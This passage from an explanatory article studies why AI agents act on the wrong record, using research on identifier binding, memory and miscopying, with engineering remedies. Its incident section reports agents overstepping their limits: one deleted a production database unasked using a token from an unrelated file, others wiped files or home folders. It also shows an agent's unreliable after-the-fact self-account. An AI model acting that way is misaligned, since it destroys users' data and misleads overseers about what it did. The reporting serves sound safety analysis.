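*Y*(*i*) = *a* · *N*(*i*; *p*, σ) + *b* · [*i* = *l*] + *c* · [*i* = *r*]

The first term is a bell curve centred on row *p*, the row indicated by position, and its width σ is greatest for rows in the middle. The other two terms each raise the score of one row: *l*, which contains the name in the question, and *r*, which contains the item the pointer refers to. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* were fitted to the model's behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 1, the formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's answer probabilities, compared with 0.44 for a version that used only position.

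In ordinary use, *p*, *l* and *r* all refer to the same row, so the model normally picks that row. But the bell curve also gives some weight to neighbouring rows, so the formula suggests that the model could pick one of them if the name and pointer signals became too weak to outweigh a blurred position signal. Long contexts seem to make this more likely. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues spread 10,000 tokens of filler through the list, the name signal weakened in the two-billion-parameter model they tested. The position signal also nearly disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first group.

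Column order also matters. A model reads left to right, so it can attach a name to an item later in the row but not to an earlier one. If the answer comes first, as the order number does in the shop's table, the model relies more on the pointer.

These experiments changed the models' activations to separate the signals, so they don't show how often an unaltered model picks a neighbouring row. The nine models, which had 2 to 72 billion parameters, were also older than those most current agents use.

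A model can have the right value available and still answer with another. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) found that models that failed binding tests usually gave a wrong candidate instead of no answer. A simple classifier trained on the model's last-layer activations could still recover the correct value from these failures far more often than chance. In a test where the correct pair was a long way back, restating it close to the question raised a three-billion-parameter model's score from 0 to 399 out of 400. The Observe stage does something similar when it writes `Q123456` into its record shortly before the call. The study used artificial lists and doesn't claim that the same explanation covers every failure in ordinary documents.

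### Interference from earlier items

A model might use a leftover identifier, such as order 1017, even though it isn't in the current customer's table. To explain why, researchers have used the psychological concept of proactive interference, in which something learned earlier disrupts the recall of something learned later.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a long stream of entries such as "visual art: Braque; tools: hook remover; visual art: Pollock". Up to 46 categories each received 3 to 400 values, in mixed order, and the model had to give the last value for each. The answer was always the category's most recent entry, so the task required little searching. Similarly, in a support session, "the order we are dealing with" refers to a different order with each customer, although no order record changes.

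Accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of values, so going from 10 values to 20 reduced it about as much as going from 100 to 200. With few values, the wrong answers were mostly earlier values for the same category, usually ones just before the last. With more, they came from much further back, and at the highest counts models increasingly gave values that had never appeared.

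*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) tested whether earlier items disrupt recall of later ones more than the reverse. They did in all 39 models tested, whereas people usually show the opposite pattern. The models typically answered with one of the early items, and less than 1% of errors were invented values. If agents behave the same way, a wrong order number will usually be a real one from earlier in the session, so checking that the order exists won't catch the mistake.

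*When Context Changes* (2026) likewise treats such errors as competition between stored associations. It notes that, unlike a person who forgets, the model still has both the old and new statements in its context when it answers.

Wang and Sun argue that length alone doesn't cause these errors. In one experiment, they kept the stream the same length and changed only the number of categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was right nearly 100% of the time with two categories and less than 5% of the time with all 46. This is fairly good news for agents, because a refund call needs only one order number, which is much closer to the two-category test.

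Larger models resisted interference better, but the size of the context window (the maximum amount of text a model can read at once) made no significant difference. Models that reasoned at length before answering did no better than their ordinary counterparts in three of four comparisons.

Wang and Sun also tried telling the model to forget all previous values for a category, which raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 values. The remaining errors clustered around the instruction, as if it had drawn the model's attention to the values next to it. The researchers got better results by inserting a question about the values so far, a made-up reply, and a new user message that started the task again. With this break, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well on 150 values as it normally did on 30 to 45.

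For the support worker, the obvious equivalent is to start a new session for each customer, which removes order 1017 from the context. But the agent then can't act on a request like "send her the same apology as the last customer". Wang and Sun finished their tests in May 2025, and few support sessions involve hundreds of successive order numbers, so their results are better evidence of the kind of mistake to expect than of how often it will happen.

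### Summaries and stored memory

The interference studies keep the right item in the context, but agents that run for a long time may remove part of their context. When a conversation grows too long, many agents replace older messages with a summary, which is known as compaction. A summary of the kettle conversation might read, "Customer has orders 1041, 1042 and 1043 and wants a refund for one item." The order numbers are correct, but the summary omits which one was for the kettle. An agent that notices the omission can look up the orders again, but otherwise it has no basis for choosing among them.

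Guo and colleagues tested what happens when later stages have to rely on different kinds of notes, though they didn't test compaction. The 1.7-billion-parameter version of OODA-Tool completed 85.0% of turns when its stages passed on structured records, with separate fields for entities, values and sources, and 82.7% when they passed on free-text notes. On turns that needed several tools, the drop was larger, from 81% to 75%. Removing the conversation from the later stages but keeping the structured records lowered the overall score to 81.5%, so even records designed to keep each value with its source lost something that the original conversation contained.

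Stored memory carries information between sessions, so a lost or mistaken link can last for months. Many memory systems extract facts such as "Zephyron Cloud Solutions: revenue $5.1 billion" from each session and later retrieve the ones most similar to a question. Similar names can cause errors when the system saves these facts. Suppose a sales representative deals with Zephyron Cloud Solutions in Seattle and the much smaller Zephyron Cloud Systems in Austin (both invented). If the system mistakes them for one company and merges their records, it may attach the Austin firm's revenue or account number to the Seattle firm. A later agent that reads this memory would copy the account number correctly and still bill the wrong company.

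Ahuja, Tanov and colleagues (2026) built DISCERN, a memory system that never merges similar names. It stores the two companies separately and adds a link that marks their names as easy to confuse. It also keeps the original log, so that a developer can rebuild the rest of the memory if something goes wrong. A language model uses search tools to look for the company a question refers to. If the search leaves two or more candidates, DISCERN asks the user which one they mean. If it leaves none, or the remaining company has no value for the requested detail, DISCERN declines to answer. Otherwise it answers from that company's record.

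The researchers tested it on ENT-310, a set of 310 questions about invented sales conversations that include pairs of companies with confusable names. The 210 answerable questions fall into four groups. Two of them bear on similar names, and DISCERN did well on only one:

| System | Asks when the company is unclear (15 questions) | Keeps a similar company's facts out (71 questions) |
|---|---|---|
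| DISCERN | 80.0% | 81.7% |
| Extracted facts and summaries | 40.0% | 87.3% |
| Agent that searches the original transcripts | 33.3% | 90.1% |

Ahuja and colleagues emphasize the first column, where none of the eight rival systems exceeded 40%. That column has only 15 questions, so the difference is about six answers, and they describe results for the separate groups as directional. These questions also test whether a system notices real ambiguity. The second column is closer to the mistake of taking a value from the wrong record, and the agent that searched unmerged transcripts did best there.

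DISCERN scores highest when the four groups are weighted equally, with 86.1% against 80.6% for the next system. The researchers chose this average because most systems score well on the other two groups, which would otherwise hide the differences between systems. But it gives one group of 15 questions a quarter of the total weight. If every question counts equally, their results come to about 88% for DISCERN, 89% for the agent that searches transcripts, and 90% for the system that extracts facts and summaries.

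DISCERN has a clearer advantage when the memory lacks the answer. The benchmark includes 100 such questions, some about a company that never came up but whose name resembles one that did. DISCERN declined to answer 91 of the 100, compared with 71 for the system that extracts facts and 62 for the one that searches transcripts. It also wrongly declined 2.9% of the answerable questions. Declining matters for tool calls too, because when the right record is missing, a similar one can look like the only match, as happened with Alex Kumar in the staff directory. However, ENT-310 tests only answers, not actions.

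### Training on where each argument comes from

Memory systems and extra stages change what a model reads before it writes a call. Another approach is to train the model on more conversations in which an argument has to come from an earlier turn. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAP*, found that existing open training sets contain relatively few such arguments. They measure how far back a value comes from as

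*L*(*v*) = turn(*v*) − origin(*v*)

Here turn(*v*) is the turn in which the call uses the value, and origin(*v*) is the turn in which the value first appeared in the conversation. If a search returns order 1042 in the first turn and the agent refunds it in the third, *L* is 2. If the customer types the order number in the same turn as the refund, *L* is 0.

Tian and colleagues generated about 9,000 conversations to train models to pick the right identifier. Before a program fills in a call, it tags each argument with its source, such as an earlier tool result, an earlier user message or a new detail from the user. The program then finds a value that fits the tag and runs the call at once, so it can repair a failed call without discarding the whole conversation. A separate model writes the users' messages last, to match the finished calls. These messages refer to earlier items indirectly,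 so the trained model has to find the identifier itself.

After training on these conversations, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 22.1% to 30.4% on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used tool-use benchmark. It also rose from 32.2% to 35.1% on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline.

To see how much the tags contributed, Tian and colleagues trained the model on the same amount of data generated without them:

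| Training data | Berkeley multi-turn average | Berkeley long-context tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None of the new data | 22.1% | 25.5% |
| New data without source tags | 24.0% | 25.5% |
| New data with source tags | 30.4% | 36.0% |

The whole gain on long-context tasks disappeared without the tags. A separate test of the generation procedure suggests why. When the researchers kept the planned outline of each conversation but dropped the tags, none of the arguments came from an earlier tool result, so a model trained on that data would get no practice in finding identifiers in earlier results.

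The training conversations used the same simulated tools as the benchmarks, with different starting data, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with those tools. This is less of a problem when comparing the last two rows, because both sets of training data share that advantage. The scores also combine every kind of failure, so they don't show how many of the avoided errors were wrong identifiers rather than, for example, missing arguments.

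Tian and colleagues trained only this one small model, and much larger models do far better without their data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025, score about 61% on the same multi-turn tasks. Whether source-tagged training would help models of that size is untested, but they have room to improve, particularly on the long-context tasks, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 fails about four times in ten.

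## Miscopied identifiers and when they match another real record

Even when a model has picked the right order, it can miscopy the order number, which it has to write out again in each tool call. An agent that looks up an order, checks its delivery and issues a refund writes the number three times, and any of the three could be wrong.

### Writing an identifier token by token

Suppose the shop now uses eight-digit order numbers, and the kettle is order 14482907. The tokenizer, a program that divides text into tokens, determines how many tokens the model has to write for that number. In *Using UUIDs in prompts is bad*, a post for the software company Boundary, Hale found that OpenAI's tokenizer gives a three-digit number a single token. If the tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, the order number becomes three tokens, 144, 829 and 07.

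A UUID such as 019befe8-7c7e-7f5e-a498-b0fcc6cf8603 has 36 characters, few of which form groups that a tokenizer recognizes. Hale counted 24 tokens for one UUID. Dexter, a company whose software categorizes business spending, puts the figure at about 10 in *Why We Replace UUIDs With Short IDs Before Sending Data to LLMs* (2026). The count depends on the tokenizer and the string. The model predicts the tokens one at a time, and one wrong token makes the whole identifier wrong.

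Models seem to copy largely by matching. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common mechanism in which the model finds the earlier place that matches the last few tokens it has written, then writes whatever came next. This works well for random strings, because a few characters are usually enough to identify the place, but less well if the same characters occur twice.

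A user of OpenAI's developer forum reported a miscopied identifier in *Gpt-4.1-mini breaks the GUUIDs*. The original ended in `abf5-333181908ab1`, but the model wrote `abf5-333181908abf5`. It seems to have continued the second "ab" with the "f5" that followed the first. This is a guess from a single example, but if it's right, identifiers that repeat a stretch of characters are riskier to copy than ones that don't.

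### How small slips add up

Let *q* be the chance that one copy contains an error and *k* the number of copies an agent makes. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

An agent that updates 250 orders and writes each number twice, once to look the order up and once to change it, makes 500 copies. The table gives the chance of at least one error for two values of *q*, which are illustrations and not measurements:

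| Copies | One error per 1,000 copies | One error per 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 500 | 39.4% | 4.9% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 39.3% |

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. Once an agent writes a wrong number, that number is in its context, and a later call may copy it. Errors may also become more frequent as the output grows. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of formula for copying a list and found that accuracy fell faster with length than a fixed error rate would predict.

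### How often current models miscopy

The best recent models copy random text very well. Guo, Yang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 to repeat random strings of 30 to 3,000 lowercase letters, with 50 trials at each length, and the copies were nearly perfect. Fifty trials with 30 letters, about the length of an identifier, are too few to detect an error rate of one in a thousand. The longest strings are better evidence because each has as many characters as 83 UUIDs. A model that usually copies a whole string correctly must make very few errors per identifier, at least in a short prompt that contains nothing else.

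Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, tested how well GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro copied strings made of two symbols and lists of 200 to 500 numbers. Accuracy fell as the inputs got longer, often to well below 50%, and it was lower when the text repeated itself more. The models also often wrote too many letters or stopped early when the string contained long runs of one letter. The researchers chose repetitive inputs on purpose, and few identifiers are that repetitive. An invoice number padded with zeros, such as INV-0000000418, contains a run of one character, but a far shorter one than those in the tests.

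Older and smaller models do much worse on long lists. Haque and colleagues gave 11 open-weight models, with 3 to 236 billion parameters, a list of 28-digit decimals to copy into Python code. With 100 numbers, 44% of runs in one batch and 39% in another reproduced the whole list. With 300 or 500 numbers, no run did. Many of these failures were omissions, with 45% of the outputs for 300 numbers containing none of them. The most accurate model, gpt-oss-120b, reproduced all 100 numbers in every run, about 20,000 numbers in total without a mistake, but it never completed a list of 300. Its failures were on long outputs, whereas a refund call needs only one number.

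In Hale's test, which is closer to office work, Claude Haiku had to group 200 items under 100 class identifiers. With UUIDs it made 29 errors in one run and 68 in the other, compared with 7 and 5 when the identifiers were whole numbers. The totals include dropped identifiers and wrong counts as well as misspellings. With half as many items and classes, both kinds of identifier led to 2 to 4 errors. Hale reports that Claude Opus 4, a larger model from 2025, reached 100% accuracy with whole numbers and 80% with UUIDs. The test was small and was run by a company that was considering building the remedy into its own product, and Hale doesn't give the version of Haiku.

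None of these tests measured how often an agent miscopies an identifier that it found many tool calls earlier, so there is still no good estimate of *q* for agents. The software that runs a model may also affect *q*. To save memory, *CentroidKV* (2025) merges similar tokens in the model's attention cache, which stores intermediate results that the model reuses as it generates text. It preserves distinctive words and numbers well, but not UUIDs reliably. The agent's transcript would still show the correct UUID, so a developer reading it would not see what caused the error.

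### When the altered string belongs to another record

A tool call with a miscopied identifier acts on another record only if the altered identifier is also in use, so the risk depends on what share of the possible identifiers the system has issued.

Version 4 (random) UUIDs contain 122 random bits, which allows about 5.3 × 10³⁶ values. In a database of a billion records, an arbitrary wrong UUID has about a 2 in 10²⁸ chance of matching one, so in practice the application returns "not found".

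Suppose a shop has issued every order number from 10,000,000 to 19,999,999, and a model miscopies one digit of 14482907. If the first digit is wrong, the number falls outside the range and the call fails. If any of the other seven digits is wrong, the number belongs to another order. Writing 14482507, for example, refunds a stranger. Of the 72 possible single-digit errors (eight positions with nine alternatives each), 63, or 87.5%, match a real order.

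If *h* is the chance that a slip matches another record, the chance of at least one wrong target in *k* copies is

1 − (1 − *qh*)^*k*

If an agent miscopies one order number in 1,000 (*q* = 0.001) and 87.5% of the miscopied numbers match another real order (*h* = 0.875), the chance of at least one such match in 500 copies is about 35%. With random UUIDs that chance is practically zero, although the agent is just as likely (39%) to make at least one copying error. Even if a model miscopied UUIDs 50 times as often as order numbers, the UUIDs would still cause fewer wrong refunds, but many more failed calls.

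*Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) lists examples from public documentation of identifiers that agents encounter, including sequential ticket and issue numbers, message timestamps and random UUIDs. Ticket numbers are the riskiest of these to miscopy, since tickets 412 and 421 both exist in any project that has reached 421. Some newer UUIDs (version 7) begin with the time of creation, but they also contain random digits, so a changed character still practically never matches another record.

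A model may take the wrong characters from another identifier in its context, whereas the calculation for UUIDs assumes they are arbitrary. Three sample UUIDs in Dexter's post all begin with `019befe8-`, the part that encodes the time. After writing those characters, a model that copies by matching earlier text has three possible continuations, and one wrong token could lead it to write the rest of another record's UUID perfectly. The random digits in a UUID don't protect against this error.

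### When a miss doesn't look like a miss

A failed lookup protects the user only if the agent can tell that it failed. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an agent built on Qwen3-32B that had to report quality problems at a factory's bonding station. The agent searched with an identifier it had made up, and the search returned no rows. It took this to mean that no failures had occurred and told the user that the station's quality was excellent. A miscopied identifier would have produced the same empty result. A tool that creates a record when it finds none would also hide the mistake, by adding a new customer with no history.

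A lookup can also match an invalid identifier to a real record. Tarkhanov (2025), in *Making Rails Global IDs safer*, describes an invoicing agent built with Rails, a framework for web applications. Each invoice had a UUID and a separate record number. The model put the UUID where the record number belonged, and the tool returned the wrong invoice without an error. Rails accepts web addresses such as `761-amazing-post-title`, so its standard lookup reads the digits at the start of a string and ignores the rest. A UUID that begins `22ecb3fd` therefore retrieves invoice 22. Although the model used the wrong kind of identifier rather than miscopying one, a lookup like this removes the protection that a long random string would otherwise give against matching another record. Tarkhanov's fix rejects any record number that contains characters other than digits.

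Even a visible failure wastes steps and tokens. *StateMirror* (2026) examined calls in which coding agents relied on things that didn't exist, mostly files and Python names. Agents that recovered took a median of three steps and 22,400 tokens before they retried with correct information. In 30.3% of cases, the agents never retried. These errors were mainly wrong assumptions about the software, so the figures are only a rough guide to how much work a miscopied identifier would waste.

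### Check digits

A shop that wants to keep its order numbers can add a digit that depends on all the others. The Luhn method, which bank card numbers use, works like this:

1. Starting from the right, double every second digit, beginning with the last one.
2. Subtract 9 from any result above 9.
3. Add up all the digits.
4. Append the digit that brings the total to a multiple of 10.

For the kettle's order, the steps give:

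| Original digit | 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit to add | 1 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |

The total is 36, so the check digit is 4 and the full number is 144829074. If the model writes 144825074, the total including the check digit is 32, and the application rejects the number before it looks for an order.

The method catches every change to a single digit. The doubling step turns the ten digits into ten different results (0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9), so one wrong digit always shifts the total by between 1 and 9, which can't bring it to another multiple of 10. The method also catches every swap of neighbouring digits except 0 and 9. This order number contains that pair, so the swapped version, 144820974, would pass.

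The Luhn method suits the errors people make, which are often one mistyped digit or two swapped digits. A model that writes three digits as one token can get all three wrong at once, and about one in ten such errors would pass the check by chance. A second check digit would reduce that share. Check digits don't help if the model correctly copies a different order's number.

If the error message tells the agent which check digit would fit 14482507, the agent may "correct" the number to 144825072, which is a stranger's valid order. *Towards LLM-assisted High-Quality Property Generation for Solidity Smart Contracts* (2026), a study of code for the Ethereum blockchain, reports a similar message. Models wrote account addresses with invalid checksums, and the compiler rejected them but also printed a "correct checksummed address". Ethereum encodes the checksum in the capitalization of the address's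 letters, so the suggested address fixes the capitals and keeps any wrong character. A safer message would tell the agent to look the identifier up again.

Tarkhanov recommends a stronger version of the same idea, a signed identifier. The application attaches a code computed with a secret key, which lets it reject an identifier that the model has altered or invented. His example is more than 170 characters long, so it uses more of the context and gives the model more chances to miscopy it, but those errors cause calls that fail instead of calls that use the wrong invoice.

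### Short aliases

The server can also hide the real identifiers from the model by giving each record in a search result a short alias. It keeps a table matching aliases to records and replaces the alias in the model's answer with the real identifier before running the call. In Hale's test, replacing UUIDs with whole numbers in this way led to 5 and 6 errors in two runs, about as few as using whole numbers from the start. A Rust component described in docs.rs' *IdMapping* keeps the same kind of table.

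Hale notes that a single token is enough to distinguish up to 1,000 records. With a one-token alias, the model can't start the alias correctly and then miscopy the rest. But if the aliases run from 1 to 200, nearly every wrong number the model might plausibly write belongs to another record. If it writes 13 instead of 12, the call is still valid in form, and a check that the alias exists will pass.

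Dexter uses random six-character aliases such as `a7x2k9` because its prompts are full of prices and quantities, and it found that models confused numeric aliases with those values. The server can also detect most errors in the random aliases, an advantage Dexter doesn't mention. Six letters and digits allow about 2.2 billion combinations, so with 200 aliases in use, an arbitrary wrong one has about a one in 11 million chance of matching a record. Random aliases take more tokens than small numbers. Dexter gives no error rates for either format.

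Aliases also need a defined lifetime. Dexter creates a new alias table for each request to the model, which suits a single question such as which category an invoice belongs to. In a long support session, restarting the numbering at 1 for each search could make alias 2 the kettle for one customer and a bicycle pump for the next. The earlier "2" would still be in the context, and if the model used it to refund the kettle, the call would refund the pump. The server can avoid this by never reusing an alias within a session.

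An alias also only works within its session. If the agent writes "I have refunded order 2" to a customer, she can't look the order up, so the server has to replace aliases with real order numbers in messages as well as in calls. A summary stored for later use needs the real number too. Showing the model both the alias and the real number would solve this, but the tools should then reject the real number, because the model may otherwise go back to copying it.

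### Readable names

Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents*, a guide from September 2025, advises developers to leave technical identifiers out of tool results where possible. It reports that replacing UUIDs with meaningful names, or even with numbers starting from 0, made Claude more precise in retrieval tasks, but it gives no figures. For calls that need identifiers, it suggests that the tool offer two result formats. In its Slack example, the detailed result includes the identifiers and takes 206 tokens, while the concise one contains only the message text and takes 72.

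Names are easier to copy than numbers because language is redundant. Haque and colleagues point out that grammar and meaning make most wrong words unlikely, whereas neighbouring digits don't help a model correct a wrong digit. A misspelled project name also tends to match no other record. But a model's tendency towards likely words can cause errors with unusual names. It might write "John Smith" for a customer called Jon Smyth, and the shop may well have a John Smith.

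Readable names may not be unique. If the email tool accepts "Alex" instead of an address, the server has to choose between Alex Chen and Alex Kumar, and the model can't see that choice. A combined name such as `alex-chen-launch` avoids this but becomes outdated when Chen changes teams. The server could keep the old name working, but it must never give it to someone else, or an agent with an old search result in its context will reach the new holder.

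### Keeping identifiers in variables

If the model writes code, it can pass an identifier from one tool to the next without ever writing it. The refund might look like this:

```python
orders = find_orders(current_customer)
kettles = [o for o in orders if o.item == "Kettle"]
assert len(kettles) == 1
refund_order(kettles[0].id)
```

The script passes the order number directly from the search result to the refund tool, and the application supplies `current_customer`. The `assert` line stops the script unless exactly one order matches, so a customer who bought two kettles doesn't get a refund for whichever order came first.

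*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compares ordinary calls with Python scripts that can make several calls at once. Its tools only record their arguments, however, so the comparison doesn't test whether passing real results between tools prevents copying errors. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) goes further and lets the model work on live objects in a running program, rather than converting every input and result to text, as is usual.

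A lighter option is to allow references inside ordinary tool calls. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, let a model make several calls in one turn and refer in a later call to the result of an earlier one. For example, the model can write `$1.events[0].id` for the identifier of the first event that call 1 returned, and the executor fills in the value. After training on examples that included these references, a four-billion-parameter model completed 81% of tasks of kinds it had not seen, up from 52%, and used about a third as many output tokens. The training also taught the model other habits, such as asking for confirmation before deleting something, so the gain doesn't show how many copying errors the references prevented.

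These references can only select a field, with no conditions or counting, and the model writes them before it has seen the search result. `events[0]` means whichever event comes first, so a request to cancel the launch meeting could cancel the weekly lunch if the search lists the lunch first. To avoid this, the model can search, read the result and make the second call in a new turn, but then it has to copy the identifier itself.

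Scripts avoid that problem only if their conditions are right. If the shop lists the item as "Electric kettle", the script above finds no match and stops, which is inconvenient but safe. A looser condition, such as any item whose name contains "kettle", would also match a kettle descaler, and if that were the customer's only match, the shop would refund it. The developer also has to provide a secure place to run model-written code. Because the model never writes the order number, it doesn't appear in the call or in a log of the model's output. A reviewer sees `kettles[0].id` unless the program looks up the order number and displays it next to the item and the customer's name.

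## Targets set by the environment: accounts, branches, folders and databases

The refund script doesn't specify an order number or a database. If a developer means to run it on a test copy of the shop but the program is still connected to the live one, a real customer gets a refund she didn't ask for.

The entity that a call reaches depends on both the identifier and the place where the call runs:

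*e* = *R*(*i*, *E*)

Here *i* is the identifier in the call, *E* is the environment, and *R* is the lookup that combines them. A model that miscopies an order number gets *i* wrong. When the call leaves the target unstated, *i* may be exactly what the agent intended, but *E* differs from what the agent assumed.

Random UUIDs turn most copying errors into failed calls, but they give little protection here. Developers often build a test database by copying the live one, so the same UUIDs exist in both.

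### What a call leaves unstated

The command `rm -r build` deletes the folder called `build` in the working directory, the folder where the command runs. The user may want this in a spare copy of a project, but the same command run in the original deletes the original's `build` folder.

Branches cause the same problem. A branch is a separate line of work in Git, the system most programmers use to record versions of their code. `git reset --hard HEAD~1` throws away the latest saved change on whichever branch is open, or "checked out", in the folder. If an agent runs this command to undo its own work on a branch called `kettle-page`, but the user has since switched the folder to `main`, the agent throws away the latest change on `main` instead.

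The command `aws lambda delete-function --function-name send-receipts` deletes a small program, called a function, from Amazon's cloud service. The account and region come from the sign-in settings on the machine. If a company has a `send-receipts` function in both its test account and its live account, the command can delete either one, depending on those settings.

A database call also gets its target from the environment, through the connection string, a setting that holds the database's address. The access token, a secret string that lets a program act on someone's behalf, determines how much damage a mistake can do. If the token works in every environment, a call to the wrong environment succeeds.

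An agent's only information about the current account, branch, folder or database is text in its context, such as a tool result from twenty calls ago. Some agent programs run each command in a fresh shell (the program that interprets typed commands), so changing folders in one call doesn't affect the next. The user or another agent can also change these settings. The old tool result stays in the context, and the agent won't detect the change unless it checks again.

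### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one that customers depended on.

The company's founder published his account a little over a day later. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, reported this sequence:

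1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes.
2. It met a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at the hosting provider, Railway.
3. It looked for an access token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway a `volumeDelete` request containing a volume ID that began `3d2c42fb`. The deletion took nine seconds, with no confirmation step.

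The volume held the production data. On Saturday morning, car rental customers arrived to collect vehicles, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway's account came after it had recovered the data. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the request, the token and the lack of any delay, but differs from Crane on other points:

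| | Founder | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Railway tokens can't be limited by environment or operation | Narrower tokens existed, but the page for creating them didn't make the choice obvious |
| Deletion | The API deletes a volume at once, with no safeguard | An older route into the API deleted at once, while the dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo |
| Backups | Railway kept them in the same volume, so they went with it | The deletion made them look unavailable, and Railway also keeps separate backups offsite |
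| Data | Three months of records missing | All of it recovered |

The sources in the last row differ mostly because they were written at different times. Crane wrote before Railway could tell him whether recovery was possible. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* later confirmed the restoration and noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented. Railway has since changed its API so that deletions there also take effect only after 48 hours.

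Each company had reasons to stress the other's mistakes. Crane wrote mainly about Railway's and Cursor's failings, while The Daily WTF, a site about bad software, also questioned PocketOS's decision to keep such a token in its code.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and hadn't checked whether the environments shared the volume ID. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of the cause. The agent wrote it after the event, in reply to a question that presumed a fault, with rules against guessing and destructive commands in its context. It could have written a convincing admission from that material whether or not the admission described what led to the call.

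If the explanation is right, staging and production shared a volume, and the agent misunderstood what the deletion would erase. The agent may instead have picked the wrong identifier, taking the production volume's ID from a list by mistake. The commands it ran before the deletion would probably show which happened, but neither Crane nor Abdelwahab includes them.

Both accounts agree that nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. If it had deleted a volume that only staging used, PocketOS would have lost much less, but the deletion would still have been unrequested. This isn't a wrong-referent error under Babu and Indukuri's definition, which requires the right tool. The agent got both the tool and the entity wrong, so a benchmark that counted only valid calls to the right tool would leave this case out.

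### A Terraform command that changed its meaning

Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, a provider of free data engineering courses, asked for a deletion, and his agent's command deleted something else. He described the accident in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources from a written configuration. Terraform keeps a state file that lists the real resources it manages, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything on that list, even if the command names none of them.

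Grigorev wanted to add a second project to the setup that ran his course platform, to save money by sharing its network. Claude advised him to keep the projects separate, but he declined. He was working on a new laptop and had forgotten that the state file, Terraform's list of the resources it manages, was on the old one. With that list empty, Terraform tried to create about a hundred resources instead of the five or six he expected, and he stopped it partway.

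Grigorev then told Claude to delete only the new duplicates and leave production alone. Claude began to remove them one at a time with Amazon's own commands. Meanwhile, he copied the real state file from the old computer in a zip archive, and Claude unpacked it into its working folder. Claude then suggested `terraform destroy` as a quicker way to finish, and Grigorev agreed.

| When the command runs | What the state file lists | What `terraform destroy` deletes |
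|---|---|---|
| Before Claude unpacks the archive | The new duplicates | Those duplicates |
| After Claude unpacks the archive | The live course platform | The live course platform |

Fortune (2026) blamed the incident on a mistake in setting up the new laptop, which caused the software to misidentify what was real. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the deletion came from a later step, when the correct and current record of the live platform replaced the list of duplicates.

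Grigorev doesn't blame Claude, since he approved the command and would have known its effect if he had unpacked the file himself. His instruction to leave production alone didn't help once the file had changed, because Terraform reads the state file, not the conversation. His approval didn't help either, because he was still picturing the old list when he gave it.

The deletion also removed backups that weren't listed in the state file. Amazon had made one at 2 a.m. every night, but he hadn't known that deleting a managed database deleted its backups too. Amazon had still kept a hidden copy. He paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his bill, and had the data back roughly a day later.

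### Moving files into a folder that didn't exist

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, lost files to Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. He shared his account on the forum Hacker News under the title *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, he had asked the agent to rename a folder and move its contents into a new folder inside it. The agent couldn't rename the folder it was working in, so it proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked.

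A command that moves a file reads its destination in one of two ways. If the destination is an existing folder, the file goes into it. If nothing has that name, the file takes the name itself. With invented names, the sequence looks like this:

```
mkdir ../launch-files            # fails, so there is no such folder
mv plan.txt ../launch-files      # plan.txt is now called launch-files
mv budget.txt ../launch-files    # budget.txt replaces it
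```

Each file overwrites the one before, so only the last should survive. Slashdot's summary of Gupta's account reports that outcome, which makes this explanation more credible than Gemini's own message. That message, again generated after the event, said that the folder command had "likely failed silently". Google didn't respond to the news site Mashable before Mashable published its report.

Every command gave the correct destination path, but what that path referred to depended on whether an earlier command had worked. On Linux, ending the path with a slash (`../launch-files/`) would have prevented the loss, because the system then refuses to move a file there unless the folder exists.

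### Paths that lead to the home folder

In July 2026, users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. The investor Matt Shumer said it had removed almost everything on his Mac. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), traced most of these cases to `$HOME`, a setting that holds the location of the user's home folder. The model tried to point `$HOME` at a temporary folder and then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

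Sottiaux doesn't give the commands, but a clean-up of this kind might look like this:

```
export HOME=/tmp/test-home
run_tests
rm -rf "$HOME"
```

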